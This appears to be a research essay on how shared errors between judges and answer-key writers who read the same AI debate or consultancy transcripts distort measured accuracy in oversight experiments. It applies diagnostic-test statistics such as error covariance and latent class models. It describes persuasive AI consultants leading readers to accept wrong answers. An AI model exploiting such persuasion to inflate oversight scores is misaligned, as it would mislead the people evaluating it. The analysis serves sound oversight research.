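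The second experiment is closer to the situation of an exposed key writer, because participants could look things up. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was right three quarters of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants gained confidence whenever they found support for any claim in the answer, whether or not the conclusion followed. Half the participants also received GPT-4's advice on what to look up, but they scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others.

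If experts behave the same way, a key writer who reads the transcript and then checks the sources will be less independent than the checking makes them appear. Experts may behave differently, though, because they know which claims matter and where to look, while these participants were mostly working outside their fields.

Another ten people answered the questions without AI output. They averaged 73%, the same as the assisted groups, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 and 6. The assisted scores clustered near the 75% that anyone would get by always accepting GPT-4's answer. If people reach the same score by following the same answers, they also get the same questions wrong. However, the ten were not a randomised group, and a few very good and very bad researchers account for much of their spread.

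A statistical model of the participants' confidence supports the same conclusion. Confidence in the correct answer varied more between questions than between participants, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the model's scale. However, some questions were harder than others, and because participants read GPT-4's answer to each question, the model can't separate the effect of that answer from the question's difficulty.

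### How often people err together

Only one of these experiments with people had reliable correct answers and also measured how often participants' errors coincided. In *Tool and Trainer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 336 medical trainees classify the nodules in 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. Tissue examination after surgery had confirmed the malignant nodules, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign ones. The AI system outlined each nodule, gave some measurements and a probability of cancer, and was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to four groups of 84, which had the AI's help during a training workshop, the task, both or neither.

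For every mistake, He and colleagues counted how many of the other 83 people in the group had made it too. The average was 47.1 without AI and 25.7 with AI during the task. That count falls whenever people make fewer mistakes, so by itself it doesn't show that their errors became more independent. But the error covariance can be approximated from it, as

covariance ≈ error rate × (share of others who made the same mistake − error rate).

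| AI help | Error rate | Share of others who made the same mistake | Approximate error covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 0.568 | 0.079 |
| Training only | 0.290 | 0.498 | 0.060 |
| Task only | 0.245 | 0.310 | 0.016 |
| Training and task | 0.187 | 0.256 | 0.013 |

Trainees who saw the same AI output during the task therefore had far less error covariance than trainees who saw none. Unaided trainees tended to fail on the same difficult scans, and the AI, which was usually right, helped with many of those. But its mistakes created some shared errors. Trainees who saw its output during the task erred on 33% of the scans it got wrong and 23% of the rest. If we treat the five wrong outputs as misleading transcripts, the covariance from this difference is (1/6) × (5/6) × 0.105², or about 0.0015, a small part of the 0.016.

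He and colleagues' own summary measure is how far the accuracy of three trainees' majority vote falls below what it would be if their errors were independent. This shortfall was 0.051 without AI and 0.023 with AI during the task, which agrees with the table. With AI in training only, it was 0.064, slightly worse than without AI. The approximate covariance is lower in that condition, however, so the effect of training alone is unclear.

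A key writer reading a debate or a consultancy may be in a worse position than these trainees. The trainees could see the scan, and the AI showed them an outline and some numbers without trying to persuade them. They rejected its wrong verdicts two thirds of the time. The covariance between two readers' errors grows with the product of the increases in their error rates, so a transcript that raised each reader's error rate by 40 points instead of 10 would add about 16 times as much covariance.

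AI judges' errors can be correlated even before anyone writes an argument. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates these correlations separately for good and bad cases, to hold the truth fixed. Repeated samples from one model had correlations close to 1. Correlations between different models were also positive and substantial, whether or not the models came from the same family. An answer key checked by one AI model may therefore share errors with a different AI judge, even if neither model has seen a transcript.

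None of these researchers has measured how often a judge and a key writer make the same mistake after reading the same persuasive text. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment could provide a first estimate, since its 106 participants read GPT-4's reasoning about questions with expert-verified answers. This would require comparing their mistakes question by question with those of people who had read nothing by the AI, but that comparison group had only ten members.

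## What shared errors do to a judge's measured accuracy

We can calculate how any given amount of shared error would change a judge's score without knowing how much occurs in practice. On two-option questions, only errors in the answer key can make the score inaccurate. The score is too low if the judge answers more than half of the wrongly keyed questions correctly, and too high if it answers fewer than half correctly.

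### The agreement formula with a covariance

Let c be the error covariance between judge and key. Sharing more mistakes doesn't change how many each of them makes. For every extra question on which both are wrong, there is one fewer on which only the judge is wrong and one fewer on which only the key is wrong, so there must also be one more on which both are right. Agreement gains c twice:

agreement = aJ·aE + (1 − aJ)(1 − aE) + 2c.

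Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, sets up the probabilities for two raters in the same way, adding a dependence term to each outcome on which they agree and subtracting it from each outcome on which they disagree. Subtracting aJ from the agreement score gives its error:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = 2c − (1 − aE)(2aJ − 1).

The term after the minus sign is the effect of the imperfect key, which lowers the score of any judge who does better than chance. Shared errors raise the score. For a judge who is right 75% of the time and a key that is right on 90% of questions, the imperfect key lowers the score by 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, so the two effects cancel at c = 0.025. The table shows what happens at other values. The last column applies the earlier correction for independent errors to the score.

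| Covariance c | Mistakes the judge shares, out of the key's 100 in 1,000 questions | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 35 | 0.72 | 0.775 |
| 0.025 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 0.075 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The judge's score can range from 0.65, if it shares none of the key's mistakes, to 0.85, if it shares all of them. In general, the score differs from the judge's true accuracy by at most the key's error rate. The 80% accurate classifier in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* scored 0.74 when errors were independent, but would score 0.90 if it shared all of the reference standard's errors.

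Without knowing c, an experimenter can rely only on these limits. If a judge scores 0.80 against a key that is 90% accurate, the judge's true accuracy is between 0.70 and 0.90. Assuming independence gives a single number, which is right only if c is zero.

### Why the usual correction can be worse than none

When c is 0.05, roughly the value in the earlier example where one transcript in ten is misleading, the raw score overstates the judge's accuracy by 5 points and the corrected score overstates it by 12.5. The correction assumes that the imperfect key has only lowered the score, so it raises a score that shared errors have already raised too far. Its result is

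corrected score = aJ + 2c / (2aE − 1),

which is too high for any positive c, and more so when the key is less accurate. With the 75% judge and the 90% key, the corrected score is further from the truth than the raw score whenever c exceeds about 0.011. That happens when the judge shares 36 of the key's 100 mistakes instead of the 25 expected by chance.

The milder example, in which misleading transcripts raise the key writer's error rate from 0.02 to 0.22, is already past that point. The key is 96% accurate and c is 0.0126, so the raw score is 0.755, which is almost exactly right, while the corrected score is 0.777. But an experimenter would need to know c to tell that the raw score was better.

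Reading the transcripts might make the key writers more accurate, since good arguments can remind experts of things they had overlooked, but a more accurate key doesn't guarantee a better measurement of the judge. If the key writers improve from 90% to 95% after reading the transcripts, but the judge shares all of their remaining mistakes, the judge's score is 0.80, which is 5 points too high. The less accurate blind key gave a score 5 points too low. These errors are equally large, but the standard correction can remove only the blind key's error.

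### Judges with no skill

Shared errors can make a judge who is guessing look better than chance, which independent errors in the key cannot do. For a judge with an accuracy of ½, the downward pull is zero, so any positive c raises the score. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* simulates a classifier that is right half the time and a reference standard that is wrong on 30% of cases, with the errors correlated. Measured against that standard, the classifier had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.65, on a scale where 0 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect classification.

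Consultancy provides a natural way for this to happen. Imagine a judge who always believes the consultant, and an experimenter who assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The judge's accuracy is 50%. Suppose that the key writers read the consultant's arguments, accept all the correct ones and are taken in by a share w of the wrong ones. Judge and key then agree on every question where the consultant is right, and on a share w of the rest:

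agreement = ½ + ½w.

If the consultant's wrong arguments fool the key writers 20% of the time, the judge scores 60%. If a more persuasive consultant fools them 40% of the time, the same judge scores 70% without getting better at spotting wrong answers. In the earlier experiments that Recchia and colleagues review, judges became less accurate with stronger consultants because they agreed with them more often. If the key writers had read the consultants' arguments too, the same experiments could have shown accuracy rising.

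### Comparing two protocols

Most oversight experiments set out to learn which protocol helps judges more, so an error that was the same for every protocol would do little harm. Shared errors from transcripts are not the same for every protocol. Take two protocols, each with a 90% accurate key:

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's true accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Key writers | Blind | Exposed |
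| Covariance c | 0 | 0.05 |
| Score | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Corrected score | 0.80 | 0.875 |

Protocol A is 5 points better, but B scores 6 points higher, and the correction widens B's false lead to 7.5 points. The measured gap between two protocols with equally accurate keys is

gap = (2aE − 1) × true gap + 2 × (difference in c).

Independent errors only shrink the gap, as the first term shows, but shared errors can change its sign through the second term. Here, a difference in c of more than 0.02, or 20 extra shared mistakes per 1,000 questions, is enough to reverse the ranking.

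The reversal would still happen if both protocols used the same judges and the same experts, because the covariance comes from what they have read. Some dependence does come from the raters themselves. Torrance gives the example of clinicians with similar training who misclassify the same borderline patients, and a judge and a key writer may likewise make errors on the same hard questions under any protocol. If so, this adds about the same amount to c for both protocols and largely cancels out in the comparison, leaving the part of c that comes from transcripts.

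Using a single key for both protocols wouldn't remove the problem. If experts write the key after reading the consultancy transcripts, the consultancy judges have read the same arguments as the key writers, and the debate judges have read different ones. Scoring both protocols with that key then favours consultancy. The bias would be smaller if the debaters made the same misleading arguments as the consultant, since the debate judges would then share some of the key writers' mistakes.

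An experiment that compares each judge's answers before and after reading the transcript, as Carro and colleagues' does, can go wrong in the same way. The judge gives the first answer without seeing the transcript, so it shares few transcript-driven mistakes with an exposed key, but the second may share many. If reading the transcript raised c from 0 to 0.05, a judge whose true accuracy stayed at 0.75 would appear to improve from 0.70 to 0.80. This problem doesn't affect the gain Carro and colleagues found, because their key predates the debates.

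The less accurate the answer key, the larger the gap between two protocols that shared errors could explain. Each score lies within 1 − aE of the truth, so two equally good protocols can differ by at most 2(1 − aE), or 20 points with a 90% key. In an early debate experiment that Quanta Magazine covered, AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% without it. Shared errors with a 90% key couldn't fully explain that 22-point gap. They could explain the 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* if its key had been exposed and only 90% accurate, because a difference in c of 0.05 could produce that advantage between equally good protocols.

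### Separate scores for right and wrong advice

So far one accuracy has described the judge. When experimenters report separately how often judges accept correct advice (sensitivity) and reject wrong advice (specificity), each class has its own covariance. Let c₁ be the covariance on questions where the advice is correct, c₀ the covariance where it is wrong, and C = π·c₁ + (1 − π)·c₀ their average, weighted by the prevalence π of correct advice. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive formulas for both measures. In the notation used here, the judge's apparent sensitivity is

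[π·SeJ·SeE + (1 − π)(1 − SpJ)(1 − SpE) + C] / [π·SeE + (1 − π)(1 − SpE)].

The denominator is the share of questions on which the key marks the advice as correct. The numerator is the share on which the judge also accepts it. Apparent specificity has the same structure:

[π(1 − SeJ)(1 − SeE) + (1 − π)·SpJ·SpE + C] / [π(1 − SeE) + (1 − π)·SpE].

Subtracting the true values gives the two errors:

- Error in sensitivity = [C − (1 − π)(1 − SpE)(SeJ + SpJ − 1)] / (share of advice the key marks correct)
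- Error in specificity = [C − π(1 − SeE)(SeJ + SpJ − 1)] / (share of advice the key marks wrong)

The same C appears in both sensitivity and specificity, so shared errors raise both measures. Sensitivity is lowered by wrong advice marked correct in the key, which is more frequent when wrong advice is common, and specificity is lowered by correct advice marked wrong.

These formulas explain why a test whose errors are positively correlated with the reference standard's can look worse than it is, as well as better. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) show this in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, contrary to some statisticians' earlier claim that such a test always looks better than it is. In the paper's example, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The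 test's measured sensitivity is too low when prevalence is low and too high when prevalence is high, and the reverse is true of specificity.

A covariance of 0.08 in each class, half the maximum possible for these accuracies, reproduces the pattern. The true value of every entry in this table is 0.80:

| Prevalence | Sensitivity, c = 0 | Sensitivity, c = 0.08 | Specificity, c = 0 | Specificity, c = 0.08 |
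|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Shared errors raise measured sensitivity, specificity and overall agreement, but at a prevalence of 0.1 the imperfect reference lowers sensitivity by more than shared errors raise it. Measured sensitivity is too low when prevalence is below one third and too high above that, while specificity is too high below two thirds and too low above that. Overall agreement is 0.84 at every prevalence, so a reader who sees only that score, which is 4 points too high, can miss that sensitivity is 11 points too low.

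### When an experiment leaves the balanced case

When prevalence is one half and errors are symmetric, sensitivity, specificity and agreement are equal, so the single formula with 2c gives all three. Debates with shuffled options and consultancies with assigned answers both have a prevalence of one half.

Prevalence moves away from one half when the AI chooses its own answer, as in open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues have a weaker judge label a stronger model's proposed answers to produce a training reward, so prevalence depends on how good the stronger model is. The same applies outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the overseer there as often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

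The last row of the table above suggests that specificity will come out too low when wrong advice is rare, as it usually is in all these settings, but that row assumes that the key errs equally often on correct and wrong advice. An exposed key writer's errors may instead be mostly wrong advice that they accepted, because a persuasive consultant leads people to accept what it argues for. If the key never marks correct advice as wrong, SeE is 1, nothing pulls specificity down, and any shared errors inflate it.

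Suppose a consultant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The key writers accept all 900 correct answers and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so the key is 98% accurate. The judge rejects 40 of the 100 wrong answers, a true specificity of 0.40, which is close to what Recchia and colleagues found for people advised by GPT-3.5. If the judge's errors are independent of the key writers' errors, the judge rejects 32 of the 80 answers that the key marks as wrong, and the measured specificity is also 0.40. If the judge instead accepts all 20 wrong answers that fooled the key writers, all 40 rejections fall among the other 80, and the measured specificity is 0.50. The measured figure is higher because it excludes the wrong answers that fooled both the key writers and the judge. Overall agreement between the judge and the key is only 1.6 points higher than with independent errors, so it gives little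 sign of the problem.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a medical example of the same effect, with the classes reversed. The reference test never gives a false positive but misses half of the patients who have the disease. The new test detects 80% of the patients who have the disease. Measured against the reference, the new test's sensitivity is 80% if the two tests err independently and 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease.

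Kenton and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this in open consultancy. Their judges were about equally accurate in open and assigned consultancy when the consultant was right, but less accurate in open consultancy when it was wrong. A consultant's own mistakes thus seem harder to catch than wrong answers it was assigned to defend. Wrong advice is rare in open consultancy, but if key writers also find these mistakes harder to catch, the transcripts containing them are unusually misleading.

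Correcting sensitivity and specificity for independent errors goes wrong in a way that depends on prevalence. With shared errors, the formula of Staquet and colleagues returns

SeJ + C / [π(SeE + SpE − 1)]

for sensitivity, and the same expression with 1 − π in place of π, and SpJ in place of SeJ, for specificity. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, a reference with 0.9 for both, and a covariance of 0.05 in each class. Under those conditions, the corrected specificity is 0.925 when half of the advice is wrong. It exceeds 1 once less than about 31% of the advice is wrong, and reaches 1.43 when only a tenth is.

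An experimenter who gets an impossible value can at least tell that something is off, even without knowing that shared errors are the cause, but 0.925 looks plausible and gives no such warning. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also tried a second correction, which the epidemiologist Hermann Brenner designed for a test and a reference whose errors are positively correlated. It and every other method they tested performed poorly in all eight patterns of dependence they simulated.

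## Latent class models with a covariance for each pair of raters

If we knew the error covariance c between judge and key, we could subtract its effect from the judge's score, but nobody has measured it. A latent class model can instead estimate c together with the raters' accuracies, if the raters' answers contain enough information.

### The model for a judge and a key writer

The basic latent class model multiplies the two raters' separate probabilities within each class of questions. In 1985 Vacek proposed adding a covariance to that product, and Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to fit the resulting model with prior information about the tests. When the true answer is A, the probabilities for a judge and a key writer are:

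- both answer A: SeJ·SeE + c₁
- judge A, key B: SeJ(1 − SeE) − c₁
- judge B, key A: (1 − SeJ)SeE − c₁
- both answer B: (1 − SeJ)(1 − SeE) + c₁

Questions where B is true follow the same pattern, with specificities and a separate covariance c₀. Over all questions, the share on which both answer A is

π(SeJ·SeE + c₁) + (1 − π)[(1 − SpJ)(1 − SpE) + c₀].

Statisticians call this a *fixed-effect* model because the covariance is the same for every question in a class. Random-effect models let the raters' error rates vary from question to question.

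The covariance has limits because none of the four probabilities can be negative:

max(0, SeJ + SeE − 1) − SeJ·SeE ≤ c₁ ≤ min(SeJ, SeE) − SeJ·SeE.

If a judge is right on 75% of questions and the key on 90%, c₁ must lie between −0.025 and 0.075. Dendukuri and Joseph set the lower limit at zero because dependence is usually positive in practice.

### Counting what the answers can support

J raters can produce 2ᴶ patterns of answers, whose proportions sum to one, so the data provide 2ᴶ − 1 free proportions. The model without covariances has 2J + 1 unknowns, and each dependent pair of raters adds two more, one covariance per class.

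| Raters | Free proportions | Unknowns, no covariances | Unknowns, one dependent pair | Unknowns, all pairs dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 13 | 31 |

With only a judge and a key writer whose errors are dependent, the model has four more parameters than the data have free proportions. With three raters whose errors are independent, the two numbers are equal, so the data can't support a covariance as well. With four raters, there are six more proportions than parameters before any covariances are added. Each dependent pair needs two covariances, so this is enough for three dependent pairs if the other three pairs are independent.

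Having at least as many proportions as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* (Jones, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) notes that many people believe it does, although Goodman had shown otherwise in 1974. One way to get more proportions is to give the same two raters several sets of questions with different prevalences. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* does this with two COVID-19 tests in three groups of people. The three groups supply nine proportions for the seven unknowns in the model without covariances, and the approach works.

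Adding the two covariances makes nine unknowns for nine proportions, but the model then has infinitely many solutions. In every group, the proportions are a mixture of the same two sets of probabilities, one for people with the disease and one for people without it. If we make those two sets slightly more different and move each group's prevalence towards one half to compensate, all nine proportions stay the same. Adding more groups would not help. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues, in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, therefore advise never including dependence terms in a model with two tests. They also recommend checking that a model has a unique solution before fitting it, because the software can produce reasonable-looking results even when the solution isn't unique.

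### What prior information can supply

Bayesian statisticians make up for the missing information with *prior distributions*, which describe how plausible each value of an unknown was before the data were collected. Dendukuri and Joseph say that a model of two dependent tests needs informative priors on at least four of its seven unknowns.

Dendukuri and Joseph's example is a survey that tested 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada for a parasitic worm, *Strongyloides*. A stool examination was positive for 40 of them and a blood test for 125. The infection rate would be 25% if the stool examination were perfect and 77% if the blood test were. The data fit equally well if all 162 were infected and both tests missed some cases. Dendukuri and Joseph used expert opinion about the tests' accuracy to choose among such explanations.

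With independent errors, the estimated prevalence was 76%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%. Allowing for covariances raised it to 85%, with an interval from 54% to 99%. Fixing both covariances at their largest possible values raised it to 91%. The result also depended on which experts supplied the priors. Priors from experts who doubted that the blood test was specific gave an interval from 53% to 99%, and priors from more optimistic experts gave 76% to 99%.

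A larger survey would not have settled the disagreement. As the sample grows, the model's estimates narrow to the set of values consistent with the data, but only the priors determine which values within that set are more probable.

The same holds for the earlier judge who scored 0.80 against a 90% accurate key. With symmetric errors, the judge's accuracy is 0.875 − 2.5c. If we know only that c isn't negative, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.875. A prior that confined c to between 0.02 and 0.04 would narrow this range to between 0.775 and 0.825, and adding more questions would not narrow it further.

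Doctors can base their priors on earlier studies of a test, but oversight researchers have little to draw on. Testing key writers on questions with known answers would show how accurate they are without a transcript, but their accuracy may differ after reading one. To get a prior for c, the experimenter would need to give judges and key writers transcripts on questions whose answers are certain and count their shared mistakes.

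A model with covariances can give accurate estimates if its priors are good. Wang, Dendukuri and colleagues (2017) simulated three strongly dependent tests in *Modeling conditional dependence among multiple diagnostic tests*. The true prevalence was 0.40, and two of the tests had sensitivities of 0.70 and 0.80. A model that assumed independence estimated the prevalence at 0.28 and both sensitivities at 0.99. The model with covariances gave 0.39, 0.72 and 0.82. However, it had 11 unknowns and only 7 proportions to estimate them from, and Wang and colleagues made up the difference with priors centred close to the true values. The simulation doesn't show what happens when the priors are wrong.

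### One exposed pair

The fixed-effect model suits an experiment in which only two raters have read the same transcript. Suppose that a judge and a key writer have read it, and that two other people answer the questions without it. Errors are symmetric, and the two blind raters err independently of each other and of everyone else. The true accuracies are 75% for the judge, 90% for the key, and 80% and 70% for the blind raters. With c = 0.05, the pairs agree this often:

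| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge and key | 80% |
| Judge and first blind rater | 65% |
| Judge and second blind rater | 60% |
| Key and first blind rater | 74% |
| Key and second blind rater | 66% |
| The two blind raters | 62% |

We can now find the judge's accuracy without using the agreement between judge and key. As before, for two independent raters, 2 × agreement − 1 is the product of their margins, so the judge's margin is √(0.30 × 0.20 / 0.24) = 0.5 and its accuracy is 75%. The same calculation gives 90% for the key. Independent raters with those accuracies would agree on 70% of questions. The judge and key agree on 80%, so their covariance is half the difference, or 0.05.

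An analyst who had only the first blind rater and assumed that all errors were independent would estimate 81% for the judge, 99% for the key and 74% for the blind rater. Disagreeing with the other two makes the blind rater look worse, as happens to the culture test in Keddie and colleagues' simulations.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) gives some further support for using a covariance here. In its simulations, an unmeasured factor affected the accuracy of two tests, much as a misleading transcript affects two readers. The covariance was largest when the factor was yes-or-no and had a very strong effect on both tests. Ignoring the factor usually caused little bias, and where it did cause bias, a model with a covariance term worked well.

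With four raters, a model can also include two separate dependent pairs, which gives 13 unknowns for 15 proportions. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for an infection of sheep and goats, with one pair of covariances for two blood tests and another for two faecal tests. In an oversight experiment, the judge and key writer might read a debate while two other judges read a consultancy on the same question. The model would then have to assume that the two transcripts did not mislead their readers on the same questions.

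### Three judges and a key writer who share a transcript

Suppose three judges and the key writer all read the same transcript. Denwood and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram and adding dependence terms only where its branches require them. In this diagram, the transcript has an arrow to each of the four raters, so the model needs a covariance for each of the six pairs in each class. It then has 21 unknowns to estimate from 15 proportions.

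*Diagnostic sensitivity of formalin-fixed faecal microscopy for the detection of soil-transmitted helminths* deals with the same difficulty for three tests that all depend on seeing worm eggs under a microscope. When every pair of tests is treated as dependent, its model has 13 unknowns and only 7 proportions to estimate them from, so it needs outside information on at least six of the unknowns.

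Symmetric errors and shuffled options don't solve the problem either. They leave ten unknowns (four accuracies and six covariances) but only seven free proportions, because every pattern of answers becomes as common as its mirror image.

Nor are six covariances per class enough to describe what a shared transcript does. They fix how often each pair errs together, but not how often three or four raters do. Take the earlier example in which one transcript in ten is misleading and raises a judge's error rate from 0.18 to 0.88 and the key writer's from 0.02 to 0.82. If the four err independently once we fix the kind of transcript, the covariance is 0.0504 for a judge and the key writer, as before, and 0.0441 for two judges. Out of 1,000 questions, one expects:

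| | Actual number | Number if errors were independent | Number from the pair covariances alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four wrong | 56 | 2 | 14 |
| Only the key wrong | 10 | 42 | −33 |

Each covariance is within the limits for its own pair, but the negative probability means that they can't all be right unless some higher-order terms are also present. Software that rejects negative probabilities would have to return different values for the covariances or the accuracies.

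Wang and colleagues extend the fixed-effect model to include the missing terms for groups of three or more raters. With four raters, each class needs four more terms for groups of three and one for the whole group, which brings the total to 31 unknowns for 15 proportions. With J raters, the full model has 2ᴶ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns for 2ᴶ − 1 proportions, so the gap between them doubles with each added rater. Their simulations and data suggest that the higher-order terms are too large to leave out, although others had proposed that they might be small enough to omit.

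Wang and colleagues' data come from 749 South African children with suspected tuberculosis. Three of the five tests (culture, Xpert and smear microscopy) used the same sputum sample, much as several readers might share a transcript. When they assumed independence, they estimated that culture detected 97% of cases and that 17% of the children had the disease. When they added dependence terms for the three sputum tests and a skin test, estimated detection by culture fell to 69% and estimated prevalence rose to 23%. To estimate the model with these terms, they relied partly on informative priors for two specificities and on the assumption that chest X-ray was independent of the other tests.

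Which tests a model treats as dependent can matter as much as whether it allows dependence at all. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the sensitivities of four out of five tests were dependent. A model with dependence terms for the wrong groups of tests estimated the prevalence at 0.29 instead of 0.40, while the model with no dependence terms happened to get it right. Oversight researchers know who has read which transcript, which helps them choose the dependence terms. In the shared-transcript design, however, all the raters read the same transcript, so every pair needs a term.

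### Log-linear models and the 2026 simulation

A *log-linear* model avoids impossible probabilities by building each pattern's probability from positive weights. In each class, the logarithm of a pattern's weight is

Σⱼ λⱼtⱼ + Σⱼ<ₗ λⱼₗtⱼtₗ,

where tⱼ is 1 if rater j answers A and 0 otherwise. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. The interaction λⱼₗ measures the dependence between raters j and l as a log odds ratio, which is zero if they are independent. A weight is always positive, so the model needs no limits on its interactions. It uses up just as many proportions as the fixed-effect model, however, and usually leaves out higher-order terms too.

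Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on simulated data in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. They generated the data from fixed-effect, random-effect and log-linear models, with four dependence structures and sample sizes of 500, 2,000 and 5,000, which made 36 scenarios with 1,250 data sets each. They fitted two models to every data set, one that assumed independence and a log-linear model that included the truly dependent pairs, with some pairs sharing the same interaction. The table gives the log-linear model's average errors with 2,000 cases.

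| Dependent tests | Errors of the log-linear model |
|---|---|
| One pair out of four tests | None, and none for the independence model either |
| Two separate pairs out of four tests | None on fixed-effect or log-linear data; sensitivities 0.03 to 0.07 too high on random-effect data |
| Four out of five tests, among the diseased only | Sensitivities of two tests 0.07 to 0.13 too high |
| Four out of five tests, in both classes | Prevalence 0.02 to 0.03 too low; errors in sensitivity and specificity up to about 0.04 |

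The log-linear model did better wherever the independence model was biased. The good result for one dependent pair may not hold in an oversight experiment, because the two other tests in that structure detected over 99% of cases and blind raters would be far less accurate.

Some errors remained even when the researchers fitted the model that had generated the data, which they attribute to small samples. Raising the sample size to 5,000 usually reduced the errors. But every error grew on fixed-effect data with four tests dependent in both classes, which suggests that the pairwise model missed part of the dependence.

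Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried including an interaction for every pair of tests, so that an analyst wouldn't need to know which tests are dependent. They used *shrinkage priors*, which pull interactions towards zero unless the data support them. When they allowed interactions only among the diseased, this worked about as well as naming the right pairs, and 99.5% of the fits converged (settled on a stable answer). When they allowed interactions in both classes, for the structure in the table's last row, only 78.0% converged. With 5,000 cases, between 43% and 59% did. That model has 31 unknowns to estimate from 31 proportions. With 2,000 cases, its 95% intervals detected the real dependencies only 13% to 15% of the time.

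The simulation can't show whether log-linear models are more accurate than fixed-effect or random-effect models, because the researchers used the latter two only to generate data. They did compare speed on one data set, where the log-linear model took 1.3 seconds, the fixed-effect model 4.1 seconds and the random-effect model about 51 minutes.

The simulated case with four tests that are dependent in both classes most resembles an experiment in which three judges and a key writer read the same transcript. But the simulated data also included a fifth test that erred independently of the other four. In an oversight experiment, that test would be a rater who had not read the transcript. The simulated samples were also much larger than those oversight researchers usually have, such as Carro and colleagues' 100 pairs of statements or the 48 questions in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment.

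## Latent class models with a random effect for each question

A model with a covariance for every pair of raters soon has more unknowns than the data can support, and it still can't describe how often three or four raters err together. A *random effect* replaces the covariances with one unobserved number per question, which shifts every exposed rater's chance of error on that question. *Random effects models in latent class analysis for evaluating accuracy of diagnostic tests* (Qu, Tan and Kutner, 1996) added random effects to latent class models to handle dependence between several tests or readers. Statisticians also call the result a *latent trait model*.

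### One number per question

Call the number t. Across questions it follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the true answer is A, a rater answers A with probability

Φ(a + b·t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Each rater has their own a and b, and a second pair for questions where B is true. The value of a fixes how the rater does on a typical question, where t is 0. The *loading* b fixes how strongly the rater responds to t. Once we know both the true answer and t, the raters err independently, and any remaining dependence comes from the t they share.

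Dendukuri and Joseph, who fit this model with prior information, treat t as the severity of a patient's illness. For a transcript, t could be how strongly the transcript pulls readers towards A, compared with a typical transcript on a question with the same true answer.

A rater's sensitivity is the average of Φ(a + b·t) over all questions:

Se = Φ(a / √(1 + b²)).

This is because we can model the rater as adding a, b·t and private noise, which is also standard normal, and answering A if the total is above zero. The noise and b·t together have variance 1 + b², so the total is above zero with the probability in the formula.

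Take a judge with a sensitivity of 75% and a key writer with 90%, and give both a loading of 1. The formula then requires a to be 0.95 for the judge and 1.81 for the key writer. On questions where A is true:

| t | Share of questions with a lower t | Judge answers A | Key writer answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 15% | 43% |
| −1 | 16% | 48% | 79% |
| 0 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 1 | 84% | 97% | 99.8% |

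Both are wrong on about 59 of every 1,000 such questions, compared with 25 if their errors were independent, so the error covariance is 0.034. Loadings of about 1.5 would give a covariance of 0.05, as in the earlier example.

The judge gets 83% on the typical question (t = 0) but only 75% over all questions, because hard questions lower its accuracy more than easy ones raise it. Some published accuracies are for the typical case, such as Keddie and colleagues' estimate of sensitivity for the median patient. An oversight experimenter needs the overall figure, because an agreement score averages over all questions.

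### Which raters have a loading

A rater who has read the transcript should have a loading, and a blind rater's should be zero, because the transcript can't move someone who hasn't seen it. On the unobserved scale in the derivation above, the correlation between two raters' totals is

b₁b₂ / √((1 + b₁²)(1 + b₂²)),

which is zero if either loading is zero.

All exposed raters must share the same t, which is easy to get wrong in code. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) inspected the code behind a simulation in *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021). They report in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that t varied between tests as well as between patients. Such a model contains no dependence, so the simulation's results for the latent trait model can't be interpreted.

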